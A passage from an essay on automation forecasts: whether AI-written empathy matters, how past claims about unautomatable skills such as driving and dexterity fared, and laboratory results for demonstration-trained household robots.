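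Effort or money spent on a reply can't fully explain its value, though. If a company spent fifty dollars' worth of electricity on every reply, the replies would be no better evidence that the recipient mattered. An experienced hospice nurse may find the right words with little effort, and few families would value them less for that. Effort and money seem to matter as evidence that somebody chose to attend to this person when they could have done something else. If so, the argument is strongest for friends and relatives, and weaker for a stranger on a helpline whom the caller may never speak to again.

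### The case for empathic AI

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the question of whether AI empathy is real. The four researchers had disagreed about whether empathy is good, but they agreed that expressions of empathy can make people feel understood and cared for. They reason that AI could improve human welfare if it helps more people feel that way.

Inzlicht and colleagues also point to the faults of human empathy. People avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of it, feel more for their own ethnic or religious group, and break rules of fairness to help someone they feel for. When they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, they saw none of these tendencies. These informal tests are weak evidence that ChatGPT is impartial, but the human faults are well documented. The researchers add that people often disclose more to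 a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged.

They call it an open empirical question whether recipients need to feel that someone made an effort for them in particular. They also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy may judge their friends more harshly, and that those who let AI comfort others for them may get worse at it themselves. They describe deploying empathic AI without telling users as dishonest and manipulative, so they agree with Montemayor and colleagues about deception.

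Perry and Cameron (2026) brought the two camps together in *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*. In one chapter, Wenger, Cameron, Orlandi and Inzlicht object that critics treat qualities of human empathy, such as effort and selectivity, as proof that it is better everywhere. They would rather ask what each source offers a particular recipient in a particular situation. For example, a man who is ashamed of a relapse into drinking may want a listener who can't think less of him, but if his oldest friend has stopped calling, he wants the friend. Perry's chapter with the psychologist Jamil Zaki is titled "Humans and AIs may fulfill different empathic needs", which sounds milder than the "never" of her 2023 title.

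Comparing trade-offs is a good reply to any claim that human empathy is always worth more, but a weaker reply to Weizenbaum. He worried about what machine therapy would do to the whole culture's image of human beings, and the culture could be worse off even if each patient reasonably preferred the machine.

*Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) is a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* with ten signatories, including Perry and the three people who wrote the 2021 paper on in-principle obstacles. The practical question in its title is more useful than asking whether AI empathy is "real", because a choice of definition can settle the latter. The answer depends on which kind of harm or loss one has in mind, and a single message can illustrate the difference.

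### A message to someone bereaved

Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel has died, and she writes about it on a grief-support site. She gets a reply signed "Jo": "I'm so sorry about Daniel. You said he rang every Sunday. The first few Sundays may be hard, and I hope you have company for them." In one version, Jo is a volunteer who lost her own brother and spent forty minutes on the message. In the other, a language model produced the same message in two seconds. Ruth never learns which version is true.

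Ruth gets the same comfort either way, and with it the benefit that Inzlicht and colleagues care about. The clinical benefits that Montemayor and colleagues describe also depend on the recipient feeling accompanied, and Ruth does. The objections that the machine shared no feeling and that its words are untruthful still apply. If machines feel nothing, "I'm so sorry" is false when it comes from the model, though true when it comes from the volunteer. The moral objection is strongest here because the site has deceived her.

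Perry's argument concerns both what Ruth feels when she reads the message and what she learns from it. She feels the same whether Jo is a volunteer or a model, because she believes that somebody took the trouble to write to her. If Jo is a volunteer, Ruth is right to think that a stranger cared about her that evening, and she may be right to expect Jo to remember her. If Jo is a model, the first belief is wrong and the second may be too. This is a real loss, but it would not show up in any rating of the message unless she later relied on Jo and was disappointed.

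Weizenbaum's fear about self-image applies least, because Ruth doesn't know that a machine answered her, so she has no reason to see herself as an object. His claim that some work should be left to people still applies to whoever runs the site.

The example also favours the machine by stopping after one message. If Ruth writes back angrily that she has no company on Sundays or any other day, Jo has to notice the change and respond to it. The replies in the two versions would then probably differ, and could show a difference in ability.

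### What experiments should find

Each argument implies a different result, and some imply none.

| Argument | What its conclusion is about | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum: some work belongs to people | what is right | no measurable gap in the replies; perhaps a slow change in how patients see themselves |
| Montemayor and colleagues: AI lacks helping attention | what AI can do | a gap in quality even when the source is hidden, mostly in live conversation |
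| AI lacks shared feeling | what AI can do | no measurable gap while the source is hidden |
| Perry: empathy matters because it costs | what the empathy is worth | a gap only when people know or suspect the source |
| Inzlicht and colleagues: expressed empathy helps | how useful the replies are | little or no gap in how cared for people feel, with AI ahead where human helpers tire |

Perry's argument also implies that the gap caused by knowing a reply came from AI should be largest when the reply claims to share a feeling or to care, and smaller when it only shows understanding. If the gap were the same for a condolence and a tax explanation, a general dislike of machines would explain it better than the effort empathy takes. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink as people gain experience with AI, citing work in which good experiences with it made people more open to its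 advice.

Researchers can test Perry's argument by showing everyone the same words and changing only the author's name. Testing the claim by Montemayor and colleagues would require blind comparisons of whole conversations. Weizenbaum told McCarthy that a cure would not change his mind, so evidence could bear on his fear only if researchers asked patients, months after machine therapy, how they had come to see themselves.

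## What earlier claims about unautomatable skills got right and wrong

The arguments from evolution, unwritten rules, touch and feeling all lead to forecasts about what machines will not do. People have made such forecasts for decades, and some are now old enough to check. The table below lists eleven from 2003 to 2019.

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, made three of these claims and quoted three older ones about driving and handwriting. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and Michael Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. Four more claims come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that video can teach dexterity. He published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is the eighth scorecard. A few months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1,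 2018 Predictions*, he settled all the open predictions dated before 2030. The claim about empathy comes from the Topol Review, a 2019 plan for technology in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) quotes it, then reviews 15 studies that compared the two.

| Year | Who | Skill | Reason given | What has happened |
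|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Autor, Levy and Murnane | driving through city traffic | nobody can write down the rules | robot taxis carry paying passengers, with remote staff on call |
| 2003 | Autor, Levy and Murnane | reading handwriting on cheques | nobody can write down the rules | software could do much of this by 2013 |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | turning left across oncoming traffic | too many factors for any set of rules | Google announced self-driving cars in 2010 |
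| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | manual work in untidy surroundings | robots are poor at perceiving and handling irregular objects | mostly holds |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | work that needs social intelligence | chatbots were bad at even basic conversation | failed for much remote work by 2023 |
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | creative work, including science and software | nobody can define a good new idea precisely enough | failed for a growing part of the work |
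| 2018 | Brooks | driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a city: not before 2032 | new technology takes decades to spread | San Francisco had a close match by the end of 2024, with remote staff |
| 2018 | Brooks | dexterous robot hands on general sale: not before 2030 | hands in everyday use had not improved for 40 years | not yet due |
| 2018 | Brooks | helping old people wash, get up and use the toilet: not before 2028 | machines for single tasks would come first | no dependable machine for even one of these tasks by mid-2026 |
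| 2018 | Brooks | carrying a parcel from the van to inside the front door: not before 2028 | years pass between a laboratory demonstration and use | no plausible demonstration by mid-2026 |
| 2019 | Topol Review | empathy and compassion | these are essentially human | raters found AI's written replies more empathic in 13 of 15 studies |

### Routine and non-routine work

The claims from 2003 and 2004 belong to a model that economists still use. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as manual (physical work) or cognitive (knowledge work), and as routine or non-routine. A task is routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer can give to a machine, and non-routine if nobody understands it well enough to write such rules. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, repetitive factory assembly is routine and manual, medical diagnosis is non-routine and cognitive, and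 driving a truck is non-routine and manual.

The model implies that computers replace people in routine tasks and raise the value of cognitive non-routine work. Frey and Osborne write it as an equation for total output:

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here S is labour that computers can replace, C is computer capital, N is labour that they cannot replace, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much N matters. S and C are added together because they can do the same work. Suppose β is 0.5, and S and N are both 50. Without computers, output is 50, and one more unit of either kind of labour adds 0.5. If a firm then adds computers worth 150, output rises to 100. One more unit of N now adds 1 to output, while one more unit of S adds only 0.25. Workers whom computers cannot replace therefore gain from them while other workers lose, so it matters a great deal whether economists have correctly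 identified which labour computers can replace.

Autor, Levy and Murnane drew the limit of automation at what a programmer could write down as rules, and gave city driving and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Levy and Murnane wrote a year later that, for a left turn against oncoming traffic, it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows. They were right about the rules, which nobody has discovered. Engineers instead recorded what drivers do in traffic and trained computers to predict it. Programs learned to read handwriting in a similar way, once engineers had enough samples of different styles to train and test them. The economists wrongly assumed that a task could not be automated if nobody could write down its rules, as do people who use Polanyi's tacit knowledge as an argument against automation.

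### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

By 2013 Frey and Osborne could see that machine learning had broken through the old line, so they set out to draw a new one. They asked which problems engineers still had to solve, and then which jobs depended on solving them. Their method had five steps:

1. They took 702 US occupations and their descriptions in the O*NET database, which scores each occupation on many abilities and activities.
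2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations whose label they felt sure about.
3. They picked nine O*NET variables to represent the remaining engineering problems. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
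4. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Theirs, called a Gaussian process classifier, gave similar probabilities to occupations with similar scores on the nine variables.
5. They used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations, called anything above 70 percent high risk, and added up the workers. About 47 percent of US employment fell into that group.

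Dentists, for example, score high on finger dexterity and on caring for others, so the classifier puts them close to the jobs that the researchers had called safe. Data-entry clerks score low on nearly all nine variables, so the classifier puts them at the opposite end of the scale.

The 47 percent figure estimates how much work machines could do, over what Frey and Osborne guessed might be a decade or two, though people often quote it as a forecast of job losses. It leaves out wages, regulation and politics. It also rests on 70 judgements, which the classifier extended to the other 632 occupations. The researchers built the idea that dexterity and social skill protect a job into the calculation when they chose the labels and the variables. The result is therefore not independent evidence for that idea, although lists of safe jobs have often used it that way.

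Some of their 2013 forecasts of fast automation have also held up poorly. They argued that truck driving would soon be automated, and they expected cheap general-purpose robots to spread through simple manufacturing and service work. Their example was Baxter, a $22,000 robot from Brooks's company that a worker could teach by guiding its arms. Brooks says the company delivered thousands of units of Baxter and a sister model between 2012 and 2018, but that robot hands in wide use have hardly improved.

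### Their second look

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne revisited the three groups of skills they had called safe.

Frey and Osborne changed their minds most about social intelligence. In 2013 they thought it was safe from automation because chatbots were so poor. The best-known success of the period, a program called Eugene Goostman, persuaded a third of its judges that it was human by pretending to be a boy from Odessa with weak English. By 2023 language models could hold a conversation, and Frey and Osborne concluded that AI can potentially do any social task that people can do remotely. They still considered in-person social work safe, because people build trust face to face and language models have no bodies. They gave the example of Amazon, which has human account managers for large brands such as Nestlé and uses AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

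Frey and Osborne conceded less on creative work. They thought AI would recombine existing ideas well but would not make conceptual leaps, because nobody can say in advance what a radically new work should optimise. They also suspected that language models were already close to their upper limit, which was wrong. In 2013 they had listed scientists among the workers at low risk, but by 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing AI experiments more efficiently than the best human expert Jaffe and Sherburn tested. Frey and Osborne had qualified their forecast with the phrase "in the absence of major breakthroughs", which makes it hard to judge, since anyone can call whatever happened next a breakthrough.

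In 2023, Frey and Osborne still thought jobs based on perception and manipulation were relatively safe, but for a different reason. In 2013 they had described unsolved engineering problems, whereas now they stressed that people will not accept mistakes from machines in physical spaces. A false reference in an essay does little harm, but a driverless car that misreads the road can kill, and a busy street produces too many rare events for any set of training data to cover. The newer argument is about reliability, while the older one was more about ability. Their case for human social skill also shifted, from what chatbots could not say to what people want from someone who is physically present. That is closer to a limit on what people will accept.

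They also described a way to automate manual work without matching the worker's skill. Electric street lights reduced lamplighting to flicking a switch, which children could do on their way to school, and engineers later moved the switches to substations. None of this required a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Factories replaced craftsmen by splitting their work into simple repeated steps. Amazon puts stickers on warehouse floors to guide its robots, and builders can prefabricate parts of a house in factories. So even if no robot ever matches an electrician's hands, a house that arrives with its wiring already in the walls needs fewer electricians.

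### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are a fairer test than famous quotations because the researchers gave dates for a fixed list of tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones. Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast gave that milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

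| Milestone | Forecast made in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | about 2022 | missed |
| Building any Lego set from its instructions, without specialised robot hardware | about 2024 | missed |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | met |
| Writing a high-school essay that earns high grades | 2026 | met early |
| Driving a truck | 2027 | not yet due |
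| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | not yet due |
| Proving new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | about 2059 | AI was settling famous open problems by 2026 |

The researchers were too optimistic about robots' manual dexterity and far too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. They expected a robot to fold shirts almost 40 years before a program did publishable mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

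Later surveys pushed the robot milestones back. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent gave a 55 percent chance that AI would fold laundry within ten years, and 58 percent for Lego, but only 16 people answered the laundry question and 22 the Lego question. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the researchers again gave laundry at least even odds within ten years. Of the 18 tasks comparable with 2016, 15 had later predicted dates. This is partly because respondents estimated how many years away each task was, and the survey kept tasks that AI might already have mastered, so a milestone whose date had passed could only move later.

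The 2023 respondents thought that only six of 39 tasks would probably take AI more than ten years. These six included solving a long-standing mathematical problem, writing a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference, and wiring a new house. By 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, but electricians were still wiring new houses.

The researchers also seem to have overrated how hard their own profession is to automate. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in about 41 years and AI researchers in about 124, while those who had studied in Asia expected 31 and 109. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts for surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers moved later, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. Even so, when Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be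 automated, more people named one in computing and mathematics than in any other category. Healthcare practitioners came third. Experts know best what is difficult about their own work, which may lead them to think it is harder to automate than other people's.

The survey's dates deserve little weight because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, half of the respondents were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half for its probability by a given year. The questions are logically equivalent, but the first produced a median of 17 years until machines beat people at every task, and the second produced 34. The survey can still show roughly the order in which researchers expect things to happen.

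### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks sorted his 2018 predictions into events he expected "no earlier than" a certain year, by a certain year, or not before 2050. He thinks they have held up well and that, where he was wrong, he was usually a little too optimistic about technology, although many readers in 2018 found him gloomy.

Brooks's caution about robots has proved justified so far. In January 2026 he reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles and outperformed jointed hands at this task, while the hands had improved very slowly. He knew of no laboratory robot of a kind suitable for homes that could get around a cluttered house and handle a single step. He had expected that demonstration no earlier than 2026 and a product no earlier than 2030, and by mid-2026 he thought the product date was also in danger. He now also predicts that "deployable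 dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that it may still improve markedly.

A "no earlier than" forecast is easier to get right than a forecast that something will happen, because it is correct whenever nothing happens. Brooks also grades his own predictions, which affects how his clearest miss is scored. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even in part of a city, before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He did not count his prediction as a full failure, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. That is a fair point about the technology, but for a passenger who wanted to know when taxis would come without a driver, he was about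 eight years off.

### Self-driving cars from demonstration to paid service

Driving is the best-documented skill that machines learned after people thought they couldn't, and it shows how long the stages of development take. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a 1987 talk, which Brooks recalls, showing a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Most people did not consider such cars practical until 2007, when the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them through a mock city. In 2010 Google announced that it had converted several Toyotas to drive themselves. Brooks first rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, on a highway and safely back to the office.

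In 2012, an expert could reasonably have said that self-driving was nearly solved, and company executives soon did. Brooks collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and none of those had.

General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024. Waymo expanded more slowly. At the end of 2025 it operated in five cities, had revenue of about $350 million a year, and planned to add five more cities in 2026. By August 2026, according to Brooks, it had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars there.

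San Francisco therefore had something close to a general driverless taxi service about 37 years after the Munich talk and 12 years after Brooks's first ride. The car could already drive in 2012, so nearly all of the last 12 years went into making it reliable.

Driverless cars still need human help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests to staff to confirm the decision, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, and Waymo paused the service. The company also pays gig workers for jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open. In May 2026 it withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents. The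 companies do not publish how often a person has to step in, and Brooks thinks this rate will decide whether the business makes money.

If household robots took as long as self-driving cars did after 2012, a robot that can fold a shirt in a laboratory today would be a dependable product in the late 2030s. That forecast rests on a single case, though, and a laundry robot can go on sale while it still makes mistakes, because a badly folded shirt harms nobody. A robot that lifts a frail person out of the bath is more like a car, because one error could kill. The time from demonstration to use will therefore probably vary a great deal between manual tasks, and it may be longest for those people most want robots to do, such as caring for the elderly.

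Software that talks can spread much faster. Brooks notes that copying a program costs almost nothing, but that businesses usually take 20 years or more to adopt new software. Chatbots have spread faster than that in healthcare. According to Howcroft and colleagues, a fifth of British family doctors already use generative AI for tasks such as writing letters. The makers of Wysa, a therapy chatbot, say that more than 117,000 patients have used it through NHS talking-therapy services. This happened within about six years of the Topol Review. A mistaken claim about conversation can therefore do damage sooner than one about hands, because people have less time to correct career or staffing plans.

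### Wrong reasons and wrong dates

A forecast about automation can give the wrong reason and still be right about the timing, or the reverse. The economists who wrote about driving in 2003 and 2004 gave the wrong reason why it would be hard to automate, but anyone who took them to mean "not for 15 years" would have been right. Frey and Osborne gave a better reason in 2013 for expecting automation, since cars did learn to drive from data, but they were wrong that trucks would soon be automated.

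Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins both claimed that computers could never drive, and one working driverless service was enough to refute them. Their argument covered only one method, writing out the rules, but a claim of "never" has to hold for every method. The claim that machines won't do something soon can rest on more ordinary grounds, such as slow progress so far or the time it takes to make a machine safe. Most of the claims in the table that have held are of this kind. Brooks, for example, gave dates and said little about what machines could do in principle.

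Slow progress can still be followed by a sudden advance, as it was in image recognition. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 they had the basic unit that neural networks still use. For decades after that, few researchers worked on neural networks, and many people declared the approach dead. Then in 2012 a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had an error rate of about 15 percent in the main image-labelling contest, compared with about 26 percent for its best rival. Brooks says neural networks "unexpectedly crushed" the competition, and within a few years they had replaced the older methods. Extending the trend of the previous 20 years would not have predicted this. The slow improvement of robot hands is therefore good evidence about the next two or three years but weaker evidence about the next fifteen.

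The Topol Review described empathy and compassion as skills that AI "cannot replicate", but the meaning of this claim is unclear. If it means that AI cannot write a reply that people find compassionate, it was wrong within about four years. If it means that AI cannot care about a patient, the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed do not test it, because onlookers in those studies rated written text. In 2019, a hospital manager deciding whether to use a chatbot to answer patients' messages would probably have read it in the first sense.

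The table cannot show how often such claims fail, because people are more likely to remember and quote the ones that went wrong. Frey and Osborne quoted Levy and Murnane on the left turn because Google had just contradicted them. An economist who said in 2004 that robots would not be making hotel beds would not have been quoted in the same way. Three of the eleven claims also concern driving, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The sample is biased in the other direction too, because a claim that something will never happen can be disproved at any time but never confirmed, so the claims that still hold may yet fail.

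The researcher surveys and Brooks's list suffer less from this, because their questions were fixed in advance. Their forecasts for robots' hands were about right or too hopeful, while the surveys' dates for mathematics and AI research were much too late. Neither included a question about whether a machine could notice that someone was upset and respond well. Earlier claims about attunement are mostly general statements that machines lack social skill or empathy, and the ones about written conversation have already proved wrong.

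## Laboratory trials of robots trained on demonstrations

For most of the past decade, robot hands improved more slowly than forecasters expected. Since late 2025, however, laboratory robots have done a series of household jobs much sooner than a specialist had predicted, and they learned nearly all of them from demonstrations. The same kinds of robot still fail much more often when someone moves the camera or clutters the table.

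### How engineers train a VLA

Teams differ in the details, but the training of a vision-language-action model usually includes these steps:

1. Engineers start with a network that has already trained on images and text. It has learned which pictures go with the word "teapot", for example, so later training does not have to begin with shapes and names.
2. They train it on demonstrations of many tasks by many kinds of robot, and sometimes on video of people working with their hands.
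3. In the same training, the network learns to output a short run of movements, called a chunk, instead of one movement at a time.
4. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one particular task.
5. Some teams then let the robot practise. It attempts the task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and further training makes the movements from the better attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning.

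According to Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), operators usually record demonstrations by moving a second copy of the robot, which the first one imitates, or by steering the robot with controllers or hand tracking while wearing a virtual reality headset. Each recording lasts 10 to 30 seconds.

Robots have different numbers of joints, so their recordings need a common format. In *WLA³*, a study from the Chinese retailer JD, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give every robot the same 32 slots for its movements. Video of people contains no motor commands, so they also trained a separate network that compresses the change between two moments into 32 numbers. The policy learns to predict those numbers for people and robots alike, and it learns from the robot recordings how to turn them into motor commands.

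Predicting actions in chunks makes the movement smoother, because the network does not have to make a new prediction at every step. If each step lasts a fifteenth of a second, a chunk of 30 steps covers two seconds. But the robot cannot react to a slipping plate during those two seconds unless it abandons the chunk and predicts a new one.

Predicting a chunk is difficult because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the operators move the arm to the left of a cup and half to the right. A network that learned the average movement would drive the arm straight into the cup. Many VLAs avoid this with a method called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement. If y is the movement in a demonstration, ε is a random number and τ is a number between 0 and 1, training mixes them as

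x = (1 − τ)ε + τy

and teaches the network to output y − ε, the direction from the random number to the real movement. Say the demonstration turned a joint by 10 degrees, the random number is −2 and τ is 0.5. Then x is 4 and the correct output is 12. Half of the way remains, and half of 12 is 6, which takes 4 to 10. When the robot is working there is no y to copy, so the software starts from a random number and follows the network's predicted direction in small steps until τ reaches 1. Some starting numbers lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, and few lead into it.

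Holson points out that a robot that copies demonstrations can only perform as well as the person who steered it. It can surpass that person by practicing, because it learns from its own attempts which movements work. Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning elsewhere to make robots faster and more reliable, but its results on Holson's household tasks came from fine-tuning on demonstrations alone.

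### Pretrained and single-task robots

Training on many tasks costs far more than recording one, and Toyota Research Institute tested whether it is worth the money. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* compares policies first trained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task, using 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

The trials were blind and randomised, which is unusual in robotics. Blinding prevents bias from an evaluator who knows which policy is about to run and might put a mug in a slightly easier place. Randomising the order prevents changes in light from skewing the comparison, as they could if one policy did all its runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The pretrained policies succeeded more often, coped better with changes, and learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. Their performance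 also rose predictably as the pretraining data became larger and more varied.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in nine of ten trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Liu and colleagues at JD tested how more training data affected their policy's performance on six tasks with real robots. The policy succeeded 57.6 percent of the time with 5,000 hours of data in the main stage of training, and 81.9 percent with 20,000 hours. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model succeeded 66.2 percent of the time on the same tasks. The comparison between companies deserves less weight than the improvement within one model, because the researchers were testing their own model against a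 rival's.

Quadrupling the data cut the failure rate from 42.4 to 18.1 percent, leaving about 43 percent of the failures. If each further quadrupling cut it by the same proportion, reaching 1 percent would take about 3.4 more quadruplings, or roughly 2.2 million hours of data. Two measurements cannot establish a trend, so this is only an indication of scale.

### Holson's household challenge

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a tournament of robot sports, proposed a contest in which humanoid and other general-purpose robots would do chores. He thought that folding laundry, the usual demonstration, suited current methods unusually well because it takes little force, the fingers only have to open and close, a camera can show whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. So he chose 15 tasks that he expected to require new methods.

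Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of the robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. Industrial machines built for one job, such as orange peelers, did not count.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | push open a door with a round knob and go in: IHMC Robotics, 18 seconds | push through a self-closing door with a lever handle: unclaimed when Holson issued his second set | pull open a self-closing door and go through: Physical Intelligence |
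| Laundry | fold a T-shirt that starts inside out: Physical Intelligence | turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button: unclaimed when Holson issued his second set |
| Tools | clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | pick out a key and unlock a door: Physical Intelligence, in an easier form |
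| Fingertips | roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | peel an orange without tools: Xingdong Era, reported in April 2026 |
| Wet work | wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | wash peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | scrub a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson predicted dates for only two tasks in his post. He expected someone to complete the round-knob door task by December, and IHMC Robotics did it by 16 October. He thought the dress shirt task was three to ten years away, because buttons are hard and it is difficult to make a strong, skilful hand small enough for a sleeve. He later told Scientific American that he had expected some bronze tasks to be completed within a month or two, silver and gold tasks over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half.

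Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December 2025, about three months after the challenge. It had fine-tuned its general model separately for each task, using under nine hours of data for most. The sock task used about eight. On average, the robots got 72 percent of the way through a task, but they finished only 52 percent of their attempts. The comparison model without robot training got 9 percent of the way and finished none. The trials used real robots, and an outsider had chosen the tasks, so the company could not pick ones that suited its machines.

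Physical Intelligence adjusted some of Holson's tasks. Some of its robot arms were fixed in place, although Holson had meant the tasks for robots that move around. The company doubts that a moving base would have made these tasks harder. Holson wanted to drop the keys into the robot's palm and have it find and turn the right one without putting them down, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table. The gripper could not peel an orange, so the company gave it a tool and did not count the result. Scientific American credited Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, but the company's own list reaches 11 only if it includes the orange.

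The two averages fit a simple account of how robots fail at long jobs. Suppose a job has six steps, the robot gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and one mistake ends the attempt:

- Jobs finished: 0.9⁶ = 0.53, or 53 percent
- Average progress: (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59 + 0.53) ÷ 6 = 0.70, or 70 percent

Physical Intelligence's figures of 52 and 72 percent are close to these. The real tasks vary in length, so the match does not prove that its robots fail in this way. But a robot that spoils half its sandwiches may still be good at each step of making one. Such a robot is still far from dependable. To finish 99 percent of six-step jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.8 percent of the time, which means one mistake in about 600 steps instead of one in ten.

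### Seeing forces with a camera

Holson had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots have none, and he told Scientific American he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras and simple grippers.

The company mounts a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers, as does Sunday Robotics. When the gripper closes on something, the rubber on its fingers bends, and often the object does too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread sinking under it. A network trained on enough recordings can use these changes as signs of force. If a rubber pad bends one millimetre for every 2 newtons, and the camera can detect a tenth of a millimetre, the image contains information about forces as small as 0.2 newtons, the weight of about 20 grams.

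This is the best evidence so far against the argument that dexterity needs a sense of touch, though it covers only contact that a camera can see, not tasks like finding keys in a pocket by feel. Asked how robots could do such tasks without touch, Holson said nobody knows yet.

The dress shirt task failed simply because Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The company said it should fix this in the next version of the hardware, so the obstacle does not look durable.

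The results changed Holson's forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, or about 2032 at the earliest. He had not expected even a demonstration of useful work in a home so soon. He still thinks reliability and safety will take years to achieve, as reliability did for Waymo's cars. Robots with legs are a particular safety problem because a humanoid that starts to fall has to swing a leg forward very fast, which can injure someone nearby, and one that loses power falls over. Holson prefers a robot with arms and a head on a wheeled base.

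### The harder second set

Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* that robots had finished nearly all of his first tasks about a year and three months sooner than he expected. He then set 15 more.

Several of these tasks require speed, which none in the first set did. A robot has to catch an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammer a nail flush with the wood, or wind up a yo-yo and throw it. Others have many steps or need a lot of strength. In one, the robot must pull a bag out of a bin, carry it through a door, down some steps and through a gate, and then wheel the outdoor bin to the kerb. A robot is allowed 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet, ten times as long as Holson took. In one task, the robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door, which the robot has to open while holding its end of the table.

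Some tasks test finger control. The robot has to open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding, or deal itself five cards and sort them without showing them to an opponent. Holson described the robots of the time as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". His wife, a preschool teacher, had told him that children need help opening snack packets.

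He also made the cleaning test stricter. Readers had complained that the first-round robots might only be waving a sponge, so the new task is to remove a large ketchup spill without leaving residue. But he dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed because he could not get companies to follow it.

There appear to be no public reports of a robot winning a medal in this second set. Results from a separate contest in August 2026 are similar for one of its tasks. According to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026), humanoid robots broke sprint records but struggled at practical tasks such as hammering nails. Holson's medals can show that a robot has succeeded once, but teams don't have to report failures, so an unclaimed medal may mean that every team failed or that no team tried.

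### Generalist's 99 percent

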